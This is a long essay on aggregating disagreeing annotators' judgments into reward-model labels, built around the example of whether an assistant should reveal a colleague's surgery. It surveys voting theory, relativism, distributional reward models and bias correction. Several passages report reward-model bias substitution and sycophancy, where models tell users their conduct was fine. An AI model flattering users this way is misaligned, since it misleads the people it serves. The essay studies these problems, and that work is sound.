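Carefully selected annotators can still disagree. Suppose seventy annotators who meet every reasonable condition consider the harder version of Dana's case, in which Dana has already told half the office. Of the seventy, 54 prefer reply A, which keeps quiet about the surgery, and 16 prefer reply B. The developer needs a rule for turning those judgments into training data. The best-known rules were developed for problems in which a correct answer exists before anyone votes, and they treat disagreement as error.

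### When a majority is likely to be right

The classic argument for trusting majorities is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that each judge is right with the same probability, which is above one half. It also assumes that the judges err independently of one another. A majority is then more likely to be right than a single judge, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of judges grows. With 11 judges who are each right with probability 0.6, the chance that at least six of them are right is:

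Σ (k = 6 to 11) C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11−k) ≈ 0.75

If 101 judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 25% of the time, and adding judges lowers that figure. These figures assume that the judges make their errors independently. If all 11 judges rely on the same misleading note and always vote together, their majority is no more accurate than one judge.

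Suppose 54 judges prefer A and 16 prefer B. Under Condorcet's assumptions, if A and B were equally likely to be correct beforehand and each judge is right with probability 0.6, the odds in favour of A are (0.6/0.4)^(54−16), or nearly five million to one. The developer could then safely discard the sixteen dissenting labels. The natural logarithm of those odds is 15.4, but a reward model fitted to the same seventy labels would learn a score gap of only 1.22. The score gap is smaller because it reflects how often people will choose A over B, rather than how confident we should be that A is correct.

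The theorem doesn't help if the seventy votes themselves decide which reply is more appropriate, because the majority would then be right by definition, however small it was. But the correct answer can depend on other people's judgments, as long as it is independent of the votes being counted. Suppose the correct answer is whichever reply most of a large company's staff favour, and 60% of them favour A. By the same calculation, a random sample of 11 will contain a majority for A about 75% of the time. The other 40% have not failed to detect anything, though, because 0.6 here measures how divided the staff are.

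Coyne uses this difference to decide between a single label and a proportion. When annotators provide evidence of an objective fact, reasoning like Condorcet's can justify a single label. A single label is also usually enough when annotators stand in for the designers, because the designers' preferences are fairly uniform and disagreement is mostly noise. But when annotators provide evidence of a community's standards, Coyne recommends a proportion, because the division of opinion is part of what the developer is trying to learn.

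### Estimating who is reliable

Condorcet's judges are all equally good, which annotators are not. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating each judge's reliability when nobody knows the correct answers. They illustrated it with anaesthetists who had assessed the same patients and reached different conclusions. The method assumes that every case has a true label that nobody observes, and that judges err independently given that label. It proceeds as follows:

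1. Guess the true labels, usually by majority vote.
2. Use the guesses to estimate how often each annotator gives each answer when the true label is A, and when it is B.
3. Recalculate the probability of each true label, giving more weight to annotators with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

One good annotator can outweigh two mediocre ones. If an annotator who is right 90% of the time chooses A, and two who are right 60% of the time choose B, the odds in favour of A are 9 to 2.25, or 4 to 1. The method therefore gives A a probability of 80%, assuming both labels were equally likely at the start.

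The method estimates the labels and error rates that best explain who agreed with whom, without comparing anyone's answers with the truth. Suppose that in hundreds of disclosure cases, the same 54 annotators always prefer the more discreet reply and the same 16 always prefer the more informative one. Its estimates will be that the 54 are always right and the 16 always wrong, so a vote by one of the 16 counts as evidence for the opposite answer. The reverse would fit the data equally well, and the method favors the 54 only because it starts from the majority's answers.

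Judging raters by how often they agree with the majority is a reasonable starting point for medical assessments, since doctors are usually right. But when the correct answer depends on people's judgments, this method settles disputes in favour of the larger group while appearing to measure the quality of the smaller group's judgments.

If judgments make the label true, "reliable" has to mean something else. It could mean that an annotator meets the favourable conditions, for instance by reading the whole case and giving the same answer when asked again. It could also mean that she is a good informant about her community, which a developer could check by asking other members. Neither test requires assuming that dissenters are wrong about the disputed case. Coyne argues that agreement between annotators is a sensible check when they are aiming at one standard, but not when they represent a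 varied population or are setting the standard themselves.

### What a lasting split could mean

Annotators may disagree for uninteresting reasons. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of posts labelled hateful or offensive, concedes that a 2–1 vote could mean only that one annotator misread the post. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that ratings and comparisons produce sharp disagreement about mostly different items, so changing the format can also make a split disappear. According to the survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), repeated judgments allow researchers to estimate whether variation comes from an ambiguous item, an annotator's stable tendencies, a difference between subgroups or a change of context.

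Suppose the 54–16 split survives all these checks. There are at least four things it could mean, and each calls for different training data.

| What the split means | Suitable training data | How to record 54–16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither reply is more appropriate | A tie, or no label | A gap of 0, or nothing |
| Each group has its own correct answer | Separate models | A for some groups, B for others |
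| The majority's answer is correct because a rule makes it so | A single label | A |
| Appropriateness is a matter of degree | A proportion or a rating | 0.77, or the average rating |

The case for a tie is that a norm may require agreement among all suitable judges. Michael Smith (1989) describes a similar possibility for morality. On Smith's preferred theory, an act is right if people would desire to do it after deliberating according to valid principles, and all rational creatures who reasoned this way would share the desire. If no such principles exist, every judgment that an act is right is, strictly speaking, false. Smith adds that we could then revise our concept of rightness rather than give it up. The consequences for office manners would be milder, since judges who disagree about half-public news may still agree that nobody should email Dana's medical file to the whole company.

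Recording 0.77 here would be a mistake because it would train the reward model to favour A when A is no more appropriate than B. Coyne argues that when reasonable people persistently disagree and no standard settles the matter, annotators cannot provide evidence about it. The assistant still has to reply, so the designers must choose for themselves or let a body with authority choose.

Majority rule could provide that authority if someone adopted it in advance. A would then be the correct answer in the same way that a motion passes, and a single label would record the result. Coyne calls majority rule the default way of settling disagreements, and notes that the losers have more reason to comply if they vote on many issues and sometimes win. They would not have that reason if the same sixteen people lost every vote about disclosure.

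If appropriateness is a matter of degree, as height is, a proportion seems the natural label, though it omits how strongly people feel, as a binary label does. Fifty-four mild preferences and sixteen furious objections still give a proportion of 0.77, so a developer who thinks appropriateness comes in degrees should also ask for ratings. With or without ratings, training the language model can erase differences of degree, just as it can turn a 62–38 split into nearly uniform behaviour.

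### If each group has its own answer

Perhaps the 54 come from workplaces where people keep medical news private and the 16 from workplaces where people share it. If "appropriate" means "appropriate by our standards", both groups can be right, and the figure of 0.77 describes neither group's standards.

This is one response to what philosophers call the problem of non-convergence. If something is valuable because it tends to produce a certain response in us, and people respond differently, then it seems that either nothing is valuable or things are valuable only relative to each person. In the second case, people who appear to disagree may be talking past each other. *Disagreeing in context* (Marques, 2015) gives the example of two excellent cooks. Clarissa calls cow's tongue disgusting, and Jennifer replies that it is delicious. If each is describing her own standard of taste, both statements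 are true and each could accept the other's, but they still seem to disagree.

López de Sa proposes that words like "disgusting" presuppose that the speakers are alike, and if they were, one of them would be wrong. Marques objects that the impression of disagreement should then vanish once the speakers discover that they differ. It does vanish when two people with different standards of wealth argue about whether a lottery winner is "rich". Marques suggests that the conflict over taste and values persists because these judgments help people coordinate, so a difference in attitudes can be an obstacle even when nobody has a false belief. This seems to fit disclosure particularly well, because the two halves of Dana's office cannot both have their way about whether the assistant mentions the surgery, whereas Clarissa and Jennifer can order different meals.

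Egan (2021), in *What Kind of Relativism is Right for You?*, compares four ways to make a subject less than fully objective without saying that everyone is wrong about it:

- Relationalism makes the property itself a relation, such as being tasty to people of a certain kind. Both cooks can be right, but only because they are not contradicting each other.
- John MacFarlane's relativism makes the truth of a statement depend on who is assessing it. It explains why someone might have to retract a statement that was correct when she made it.
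- *De se* relativism, from the Latin for "about oneself", is a theory of thought. To accept that Vegemite is tasty is to attribute to oneself a disposition to enjoy it.
- Fragmentalism and its relatives hold that reality itself is not the same from every standpoint, or consists of fragments that do not fit together.

Egan has defended the *de se* view of value. According to *Relativism of Values and De Se Attitudes* (Jabbari, Javadi and Legenhausen, 2022), Egan borrows Lewis's theory of value, on which someone who judges a thing valuable attributes to herself a disposition to desire to desire it. This is meant to solve the problem of non-convergence. When two people disagree, one accepts the same content that the other rejects, so the disagreement is real, but the content can be true of one person and false of the other. On an analogous view of disclosure, one colleague could correctly accept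 that reply B is appropriate, and Dana could correctly reject it.

Jabbari and colleagues argue that Egan's objections to this view's rivals also apply to the view itself, and that any way of answering them would help the rivals too. Dreier (2009), in *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement*, likewise argues that two alternatives to the simplest form of relativism do not solve the problem of disagreement, though they promise to. Egan suspects that different subjects may need different treatments.

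A developer can leave much of this dispute open, but has to decide whose standard the assistant should apply. The assistant can use the user's standard for the tone of a reply. That standard would be a bad choice for disclosures, because an assistant personalised to the curious colleague would reveal the surgery to the people who most enjoy gossip. The office's standard is a better candidate, but if the office is divided, the developer still has to decide whose standard to use.

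*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) reports that separate models of individual annotators are less accurate for people who disagree with the others. The number of labels a person had provided made no significant difference, so collecting more labels from dissenters may not fix this. If one assistant has to serve everyone, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes conditions under which the best single policy maximises the average reward across types of user. Calculating that average may require knowing each annotator's type, which datasets often do not record.

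### Majorities that contradict one another

Voting can go wrong even when everybody accepts the same rule. Suppose a disclosure is appropriate if and only if the recipient needs the information and the subject would agree to share it. A colleague covering Dana's work asks the assistant why Dana cannot take calls, and three judges consider whether the assistant may mention Dana's surgery.

| | Does the colleague need to know? | Would Dana agree? | Is it appropriate? |
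| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both requirements and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts with several judges. In 2002, Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that it extends beyond majority voting. No rule can guarantee complete and consistent collective judgments on connected questions like these if it can take any combination of consistent individual judgments as input, gives all judges equal weight and treats every proposition in the same way.

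The assistant would learn to mention the surgery if the developer used a rubric that asked about need and consent separately, but to keep quiet if the developer asked only for the overall verdict. Balagopalan and colleagues also found that asking about features gave different results from asking for a verdict, but their annotators may have been applying the rules differently in the two tasks. In this example, all three judges apply the rule perfectly, so training them better would not remove the conflict.

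If there is an independent fact about need and consent, we can compare how accurate the two procedures are. Suppose the disclosure is appropriate and each of 11 judges independently has a 0.6 probability of being right on each question. Voting on the two questions separately gives the right answer 57% of the time. Voting on the verdict is right only 17% of the time, because a judge has to be right about both questions to say yes. When the disclosure is inappropriate, voting on the verdict does better. A reward model trained on overall verdicts may therefore be too reluctant to disclose, even if no annotator is especially cautious.

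If the judges' votes make the answer correct, no such comparison is possible. The developer has to decide whether the judges have authority over the two questions or over the verdict. This complicates Coyne's main recommendation, to divide annotation into separate dimensions and treat each in the way that suits it. Coyne accepts that developers must then decide how to weigh the dimensions, but the paradox can arise even when everyone agrees on how to combine them.

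Keeping the proportion of judges who say yes to each question does not solve the problem either. Two-thirds say yes to each, and multiplying those proportions gives 44%, but only a third think the disclosure is appropriate. The developer also needs to record which judge gave which answers. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends preserving this kind of information, including who disagrees with whom and on which items, before deciding how a system should handle the disagreement.

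### From majority labels to juries

In 2021, Mitchell Gordon and colleagues examined how much scoring a model against majority labels overstates its performance. They pointed out that systems for detecting toxic comments scored very well on tests but annoyed many of their users. They estimated how consistent individual annotators were, used this to separate stable opinions from noise, and compared each prediction with the stable opinions instead of the majority label. One system's measured performance fell from 0.95 to 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

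Separating noise from real disagreement also matters in Dana's case, where a reward model that favours A agrees with 77% of the seventy judgments. If asking again showed that six of the sixteen dissenters had made a mistake and actually preferred A, agreement would rise to 86%. The remaining 14% would be real disagreement, and no single answer could match everyone's preference.

In 2022, Gordon and colleagues proposed jury learning, a way to choose openly between the groups. They trained a model to predict how each annotator in a dataset would label a new comment. A developer then specifies a jury, for instance by requiring that half its members belong to a group often targeted by abuse, and the system predicts the jurors' verdicts. The juries that practitioners composed in the study changed 14% of the classifications. Coyne quotes the researchers' view that no classifier can make every user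 happy, so "we have to make a choice". Coyne considers jury learning a clear example of treating annotators as authorities.

However, the system only predicts the jurors' votes. If a disclosure's appropriateness depends on actual votes, predicted votes are only evidence of whether it is appropriate, like the results of an opinion poll. The predictions are also likely to be least accurate for people with unusual opinions, whom a developer might most want to add to a jury.

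*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) extends the idea to reward models. It describes a method that represents each annotator's scores as a weighted mixture of a few shared reward functions, so that each annotator can be described by a short list of weights. The resulting personal models serve as potential jurors, and a voting rule determines the winning reply. The developer still has to choose the rule, since no voting rule has every desirable property.

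Majority labels remain common. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* found that training on them made a model overconfident on posts near the boundary between hateful and merely offensive, where people disagree most. The paper tested one older type of model on one dataset, and only hypothesizes that the result extends to reward models.

### How a single score combines different groups

Reward models trained on individual choices rather than majority labels still combine people's judgments, by a rule that few developers have deliberately chosen. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes the standard method as fitting one score to the average probability that annotators prefer each reply. In 2024, Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that standard training implicitly applies a voting rule called the Borda count when choices depend on "hidden context",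 meaning something that affects the annotator but is not available to the reward model, such as the annotator's values or instructions. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), by Wang, He and colleagues, also notes this result.

Under the Borda count, an option earns a point each time a voter ranks it above another option. Suppose 100 people rank three things the assistant could say about Dana:

| | 55 people | 45 people | Borda points |
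| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Dana had surgery" | First | Last | 110 |
| "Dana is recovering" | Second | First | 145 |
| "Dana is on leave" | Last | Second | 45 |

"Dana is recovering" wins, although 55 people prefer the reply about the surgery. If the training data contain every pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 1.5 for "Dana is recovering", 1.0 for the surgery reply and 0 for "Dana is on leave". The reward model therefore predicts that 63% of people prefer "Dana is recovering" to the surgery reply, when only 45% do. More data from the same people would not correct this, because one score per reply cannot fit all three comparisons. If the developer had left out "Dana is on leave", the model would have given the surgery reply the higher score.

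The Borda result may be an attractive compromise here, but it depends on which alternatives happened to be in the dataset, which is an odd basis for deciding whether a disclosure is appropriate. It can also differ from an average of how strongly people feel, because ranks record only order.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which a model predicts a range of possible scores for each reply instead of one number. A wide range can reveal that hidden context matters, even if nobody recorded that context.

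### Reward models that predict a range of judgments

Collecting several human judgments of every pair is expensive, so some researchers have simulated them. Padmakumar and colleagues had a language model judge each training pair ten times and used the votes to set the margin by which the preferred reply should outscore the other. A unanimous vote gives a margin of 1, an 8–2 vote gives 0.6 and an even split gives 0. On prompts with several correct answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and estimated user preferences rose from 0.57 to 0.63. It stayed at 0.80 on prompts with only one correct answer. However, the disagreement came from randomness in one language model's replies, and the researchers acknowledge that the evidence is mixed on whether language models represent the variety of human preferences well.

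Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, start from the proportion of annotators who prefer each reply, and try to distinguish disputed pairs from pairs of nearly identical replies, which a single score gap cannot do. Their model gives each reply a mean score r and a standard deviation s, and calculates:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

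Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Comparisons alone cannot determine the means and standard deviations, because doubling all of them leaves every prediction unchanged. The researchers therefore add two rough labels for each reply, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, a reply that 84% of judgments place above 0 and 50% place above 1 has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1. If those shares are 60% and 40%, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 2.

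Fang and colleagues prove that two such thresholds are enough to identify both numbers, and report better results than other methods on four datasets in which people's or AI judges' preferences differ. But existing datasets rarely contain these labels, so the researchers generated them with other reward models and AI judges. The estimated spread of opinion therefore partly reflects how those systems score replies.

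A normal distribution also has only one peak. If half of Dana's colleagues think it's fine to mention the surgery and half think it's outrageous, the distribution's centre falls on a lukewarm opinion that nobody holds. Wang and colleagues avoid this by using diffusion, a technique best known for generating images. Their model starts with random noise and refines it step by step into a score for the reply. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of scores that can have any number of peaks. Compared with repeated human annotations, the predicted distributions had more distinct peaks where people disagreed more. On five benchmarks, the model matched or beat comparable reward models, and language models trained with it improved.

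One version of the model learned from 273,000 pairs of replies labeled only with which one was chosen. The researchers gave it artificial target scores with the same gap for every pair, so the targets contained no information about how many people would have chosen differently. Another version learned from separate ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. A reply can receive different scores on these qualities even when everyone agrees about it, so more than one peak in the distribution of scores does not always mean that people are divided.

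Even with an accurate distribution of judgments, we still need a rule for turning it into a decision. Wang and colleagues average the samples for ordinary scoring, but they also test a more cautious score that penalises uncertainty. Suppose half of the judges give a reply that mentions the surgery 9 out of 10 and the other half give it 2, while everyone gives "Dana is on leave" a 5. Ranking the replies by average score puts the one that mentions the surgery first, 5.5 to 5. Ranking them by their lowest scores puts "Dana is on leave" first, 5 to 2. Both rules use the same correct prediction of what people think, and the choice between them depends on how much weight a strong objection should have.

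## Correcting a reward model when the judges change

An accurate reward model can become inaccurate even if its developers don't change it, because people change their minds. Suppose that in 2026 the seventy annotators judged the version of the case where Dana has already told half the office, and 54 of them preferred reply A. In 2031 the developer puts the same case to seventy new annotators, and 50 of them prefer reply B, which mentions the surgery. The old reward model still scores A 1.22 points higher than B, so it matches only 29% of the new labels, compared with 77% of the old ones.

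When the judges change, retraining the reward model on the new labels improves it only if the new annotators are better judges or their judgments now set the standard. People can also change for the worse.

### When everyone changes for the worse

The philosopher Simon Blackburn used this possibility to attack the comparison between moral qualities and colours. He argued that if everyone came to think mistreating animals was permissible, that would not make it so: "it just means that everybody has deteriorated". But if everyone's eyesight changed, it might be natural to say that the colours of things had changed too.

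Koons (2003), in *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False*, extends the worry to beings who were never like us. Koons argues against any theory on which an act is wrong because it would cause a certain emotion or desire under ideal conditions. On such a theory, there are probably possible worlds whose inhabitants have a moral duty to kick dogs. An alien species might have such different feelings that its morality would be true for it and ours for us. Or we might conclude that the aliens were practising something other than morality, which Koons calls "schmorality".

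Koons also doubts that any single emotion could set the standard. After Chinese soldiers killed almost everyone in a Tibetan monastery, a surviving monk was deeply sad about the stain on the soldiers' souls. Other people would feel anger or disgust, and none of these reactions is a mistake. Koons concludes that they are different human responses to a wrong that does not depend on any of them.

Koons is less worried about theories based on judgments, because a judgment is easier to criticise as irrational than a feeling is. The objection is therefore weaker against a standard based on considered judgments of what is appropriate than against one based on which reply annotators happened to like.

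### Fixing the standard to people as they are

The usual reply is the rigid reading, which fixes the standard to people as they actually are now and applies it even to times and worlds in which people are different. On the flexible reading, the standard changes as people change.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Peter Railton's rigid formula for colour, on which a thing is red if it would look red to normal humans "as they actually are", in circumstances that are actually normal. Wright similarly holds that if everyone suddenly became colour-blind, grass would not have to change colour, because people with our present eyesight would still judge it to be green. Lewis considered the same approach for values, on which cruelty would remain bad in a world that approved of it because our own dispositions set the standard. But, as Koons notes, Lewis thought this approach made the worry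 harder to express without making it go away.

Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, argues that the move works but has a price. On a flexible theory, an act might be wrong if the agent's own society would disapprove of it at the time. If a change in the atmosphere then made people approve of torture for fun, torture for fun would become permissible. A rigid theory avoids this result, but Vallentyne argues that it no longer makes wrongness depend on responses in any interesting sense:

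1. Under fixed conditions, a fixed group of people disapproves of acts because the acts have certain features, such as causing pain.
2. A rigid theory never consults anyone else, so an act at any time and in any world is wrong if and only if it has those features.
3. If two attributes necessarily go together, they are the same attribute.
4. Wrongness is therefore identical with those features, and people's responses served only to pick them out.

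Water is a similar case. We identify it as the clear liquid that we drink and that flows in rivers, but it is H2O, and H2O would still be water if something else flowed in the rivers. Similarly, a rigid theory gives Blackburn the objectivity he asked for by becoming a form of objectivism.

The third step is open to doubt. Vallentyne stipulates it and accepts that it fails on some other ways of individuating attributes. Smith argues that a property like blameworthiness is distinct from what makes people blameworthy, such as having acted wrongly from ill will. Someone could likewise hold that, necessarily, an act is right if and only if it produces the most good, yet deny that being right and producing the most good are the same property. If Smith's distinction holds here, a rigid standard can still depend on responses, but only on a fixed set of them, so what later people think cannot change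 the standard.

### A reward model trained on old labels

A developer who never updates a reward model treats the old labels as a permanent standard, much as a rigid theory treats our present responses. If the judges of 2026 set that standard, the fifty annotators who preferred reply B in 2031 were mistaken and the old model is still right. On the flexible reading, the annotators may be right about 2031, in which case the old model is out of date, though it could still be right about what was appropriate in 2026.

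However, the rigid reading does not always make the later annotators wrong. In one common version, which Vallentyne discusses, the speaker's society at the time of speaking sets the standard. What "appropriate" refers to then depends on when it is said, as with "now", so annotators in 2031 apply the standard of 2031. They can apply it to every period of history without contradicting the annotators of 2026, who applied a different one. To call the later annotators mistaken, a developer has to give the judges of 2026 a special status, and it is hard to see what would justify that other than having paid for labels that year.

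Blackburn also charged that theories that tie values to human sensibilities support "conservative complacency". Ross and Turner reply that these theories do so no more than Blackburn's own. The charge would be equally fair against a developer who used the rigid reading to dismiss every complaint about old labels or the flexible reading to dismiss every complaint about new ones.

### Which reading suits disclosure

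One way to choose between the readings is to imagine people responding differently and ask whether the verdict would change. *Moral Sentimentalism in Counterfactual Contexts* applies this test to several examples. It seems right to say that brownies would not be sweet if our taste were different, and that driving through a red light would not be wrong if our conventions were different, but it does not seem right to say that torturing people for pleasure might be permissible if our moral sentiments were different.

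Children seem to make a similar distinction. The paper quotes the philosopher Neil Levy on studies in which children considered a boy who wears a dress to school. They tended to say this was all right if the teacher permitted it, even if they had first called it wrong. But they tended to say that hitting another child was wrong even if the teacher permitted it.

Whether a disclosure is wrong depends sometimes on custom and sometimes on harms and rights. If nobody in Dana's office minded colleagues knowing about their operations, it would probably be fine to mention one. But managers' gossip about junior staff's illnesses could do harm even if the whole office accepted it. The flexible reading therefore suits the cases that custom settles. Neither reading applies where harms and rights settle the answer, because the standard there never depended on people's responses.

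A fixed principle can require different behaviour at different times. Koons gives the example of teasing, which may be harmless when the target is thick-skinned and cruel when the target is sensitive. The duty not to be cruel is the same in both cases, so the difference doesn't make morality relative. An assistant that didn't mention surgery in 2026 but did in 2031 might likewise have followed one principle throughout, such as not embarrassing people, while what embarrasses them changed.

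For cases that custom leaves open, Vallentyne describes the compromise of asking how members of the agent's society would respond if they were better informed, more rational and benevolent. Their standard could still change over time, but fewer changes would be for the worse. Benevolence is the difficult requirement, because it brings back the problem of choosing morally suitable judges.

A developer must also decide whether a new standard applies to old behaviour. In *Montgomery*, the Supreme Court applied the standard it announced in 2015 to a birth in 1999, but new legislation usually applies only to what people do afterwards. Vallentyne thinks we properly make two kinds of moral judgment, one from the agent's own perspective and one based on the facts of the situation. Someone investigating a complaint about a reply from 2026 might reasonably ask what the office accepted then, while someone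 training the next assistant needs to know what is appropriate now.

### Three kinds of correction

Correcting the reward model can mean fixing its predictions, improving the conditions under which people judge, or adopting a new standard. Retraining on new labels can do any of these, and the developer may not know which one it has done.

| Correction | What it changes | Evidence that it is needed |
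| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixing a prediction | The model's scores | Fresh labels from the same kind of judges, under the same conditions, differ from what the model predicts |
| Improving the conditions | The labels | The same judges change their answers when they get missing facts or more time, and stand by the change |
| Adopting a new standard | Which judgments count | Suitable judges with the same facts and the same question now answer differently, and there is a reason to follow them |

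In the 2031 example, the old model had predicted the original annotators well, so retraining would not fix a prediction about them. To choose between the other two explanations, the developer could invite some of those annotators back. Half of the original annotators and half of the new annotators would use the 2026 form, and the rest would use the 2031 form. If both groups favour A on the old form and B on the new one, the form explains the change, perhaps because it no longer mentions Dana's original request. If the original annotators favour A on both forms and the new annotators favour B on both, the groups differ, possibly because they come from different kinds of workplace. If people who chose A in 2026 now choose B on both forms, opinion has probably shifted.

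The developer could also ask whether reply B would have been appropriate in 2026. "No, but it is now" suggests that a custom has changed, while "Yes, we were too secretive" is a criticism of the old standard. The developer should treat these answers cautiously, since Wu's participants readily justified choices they had never made. Even a clear shift in opinion shows only that people judge differently, not whether the developer should follow them.

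### When removing one bias adds another

Fixing a prediction is the most technical of these corrections, but it can fail without anyone noticing. For example, reward models often score longer replies higher, and developers have tried many ways to remove this bias. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that training may then exploit another feature that raises the score.

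A typical method estimates how much the score depends on length in a fixed set of test replies and subtracts that amount:

corrected score = original score − g × length

Here g is the estimated weight on length. The correction removes the score's linear dependence on length in the test replies and leaves its dependence on other measured features unchanged, so it automatically passes a test for length bias. But the language model trained with the corrected score will write different replies, in which length may relate differently to other features.

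Lamparth and colleagues classify the outcome by what happens to the true reward, which is the quality developers want, and to features that should not matter.

| True reward after training | Other irrelevant features stay the same | Another irrelevant feature shifts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | Silent non-op | Neutral bias substitution |
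| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

They add a category for corrections whose outcome depends on which test replies the developers used to estimate the bias. For instance, a developer who estimates g from human labels might succeed, while one who uses an AI judge's labels overcorrects.

They then prove that no score computed only from the test replies can distinguish successful mitigation from contaminated success, bias substitution or overcorrection, even if the test includes the true reward of every reply. In the proof, only the language model that training starts from changes; the reward model, the correction and the test replies stay the same. The four starting models lead to four different outcomes, but any score computed from the test replies is the same for all four.

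A simplified calculation shows why the starting model matters. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of length and confidence, both normally distributed in the starting model's replies, and β is 1. Removing a weight of 1 on length then changes the trained model's average confidence by minus the covariance between length and confidence in those replies. Average confidence rises by 0.5 if shorter replies tend to be more confident, with a covariance of −0.5, and stays the same if the covariance is zero. The test replies can't show which case applies, because they did not come from the starting model.

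Lamparth and colleagues also prove that developers can distinguish the outcomes by measuring the true reward and the other features of replies from two models, one trained with the original score and one with the corrected score, and comparing the results. The guarantee covers only the features that developers measure.

In their main experiment, they trained a small version of Meta's Llama model with a reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens, which are words or parts of words. They repeated each setting four times. With the strongest penalty, the results were as follows:

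| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the replies as intended, but it also made the model more confident and lowered its accuracy on trivia. Training without the penalty had changed neither, so the penalty was the cause. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the problem.

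The experiment used one small language model, but the gap in testing seems to be common. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on removing biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show that the removal had succeeded. Five showed the true reward falling in at least one setting, including two whose methods the reviewers retested. Twelve reported an improvement after training but did not measure enough of the other features, and the remaining thirteen did not measure the true reward after training.

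One of the retested methods reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when the researchers pooled replies to different prompts. But among replies to the same prompt, four of the five reward models now tended to score shorter replies higher, and for three of them the new bias was larger than the old one.

The theorems assume that there is a true reward and that some features are irrelevant to it. Accuracy is a reasonable stand-in for the true reward in trivia, but for disclosure it may be unclear whether a feature is irrelevant. Annotators might prefer longer replies because they skim them and mistake length for care. In that case, removing the preference compensates for poor judging conditions. But if they still preferred longer replies after reading them closely, removing the preference would replace their standard with the developer's. Lamparth and colleagues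 acknowledge that choosing a feature to remove amounts to declaring it irrelevant.

### When people come to agree with the model

People's preferences may also move towards a reward model's predictions. Suppose a reward model wrongly predicts that 40% of people prefer reply A, when 77% do. The developer trains an assistant with it, and the assistant starts mentioning people's operations in thousands of offices. Colleagues get used to this, and each year the gap between the share who prefer A and the model's prediction shrinks by a tenth. After ten years, about 53% prefer A. The model's error has fallen from 37 percentage points to about 13, even though nobody has corrected the model.

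If the developer also retrains the model each year, moving its prediction halfway towards people's current view, the two eventually meet at about 71%. The model moves further than people do, but people still move six points. The final labels would agree perfectly with the model, and nobody could tell from them who had changed. Old labels are therefore worth keeping even on the flexible reading, because they record what people thought before the assistant arrived.

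An assistant could influence people by example, as in these offices, or by telling them that they have behaved well. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies from eight language models to people who had described a personal conflict on Reddit and whom other users had judged at fault. Replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for differences between models and prompts. A penalty on length might therefore favour telling people they did nothing wrong, although the training experiment found no significant change in sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If an assistant repeatedly tells a colleague that her gossip about Dana was harmless, the colleague may say the same when she works as an annotator.

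The influence can also happen during annotation. Comparing the *PrivacyAlign* annotators' labels from before and after they saw the AI-written list would show how often they changed their minds, but not whether the list had informed them or merely persuaded them.

To measure the wider influence, a developer could randomly give some offices an assistant that mentions half-public news and others an assistant that does not. Staff would judge the same disclosures before the assistant arrived and a year later. Any change common to both groups would probably have another cause, while a growing difference between them would be due to the assistants.

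### Which kinds of influence to exclude

If a developer finds such an effect, excluding every judgment that AI has influenced would exclude too much. An assistant might have pointed out that junior staff cannot safely object to gossip, and a person who changed her mind for that reason may be a better judge than before. The rule does avoid circularity, because the developer can apply it without first deciding which disclosures are appropriate.

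We also can't return to judges whom nothing has influenced, because there are none. Koons calls the belief in such judges "the myth of the innocent disposition". Even with full information and a vivid imagination, someone committed to animal rights would probably condemn eating meat, while someone else might not condemn it if the killing was painless, because their earlier moral commitments have shaped how they respond. Selecting people with the correct commitments would be circular, as it was with Wright's morally suitable judges, and people with no commitments would respond too crudely to settle much. Koons is discussing emotions and desires, but upbringing shapes judgments of office manners at least as much.

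Excluding only "improper" influence has the opposite fault, because "improper" could cover anything that leads to a wrong answer. Wright faced a similar difficulty over intentions. People usually know what they intend unless they are deceiving themselves, but self-deception takes so many forms that "no self-deception" comes close to a "whatever it takes" condition. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wright's solution is to drop the condition and presume that people are not deceiving themselves unless there is evidence that they are, such as a conflict between what they say and do. The equation is then still reasonable to believe a priori, but no longer certain a priori. A developer could similarly presume that annotators' judgments are their own and set a judgment aside only on specific evidence that it is not.

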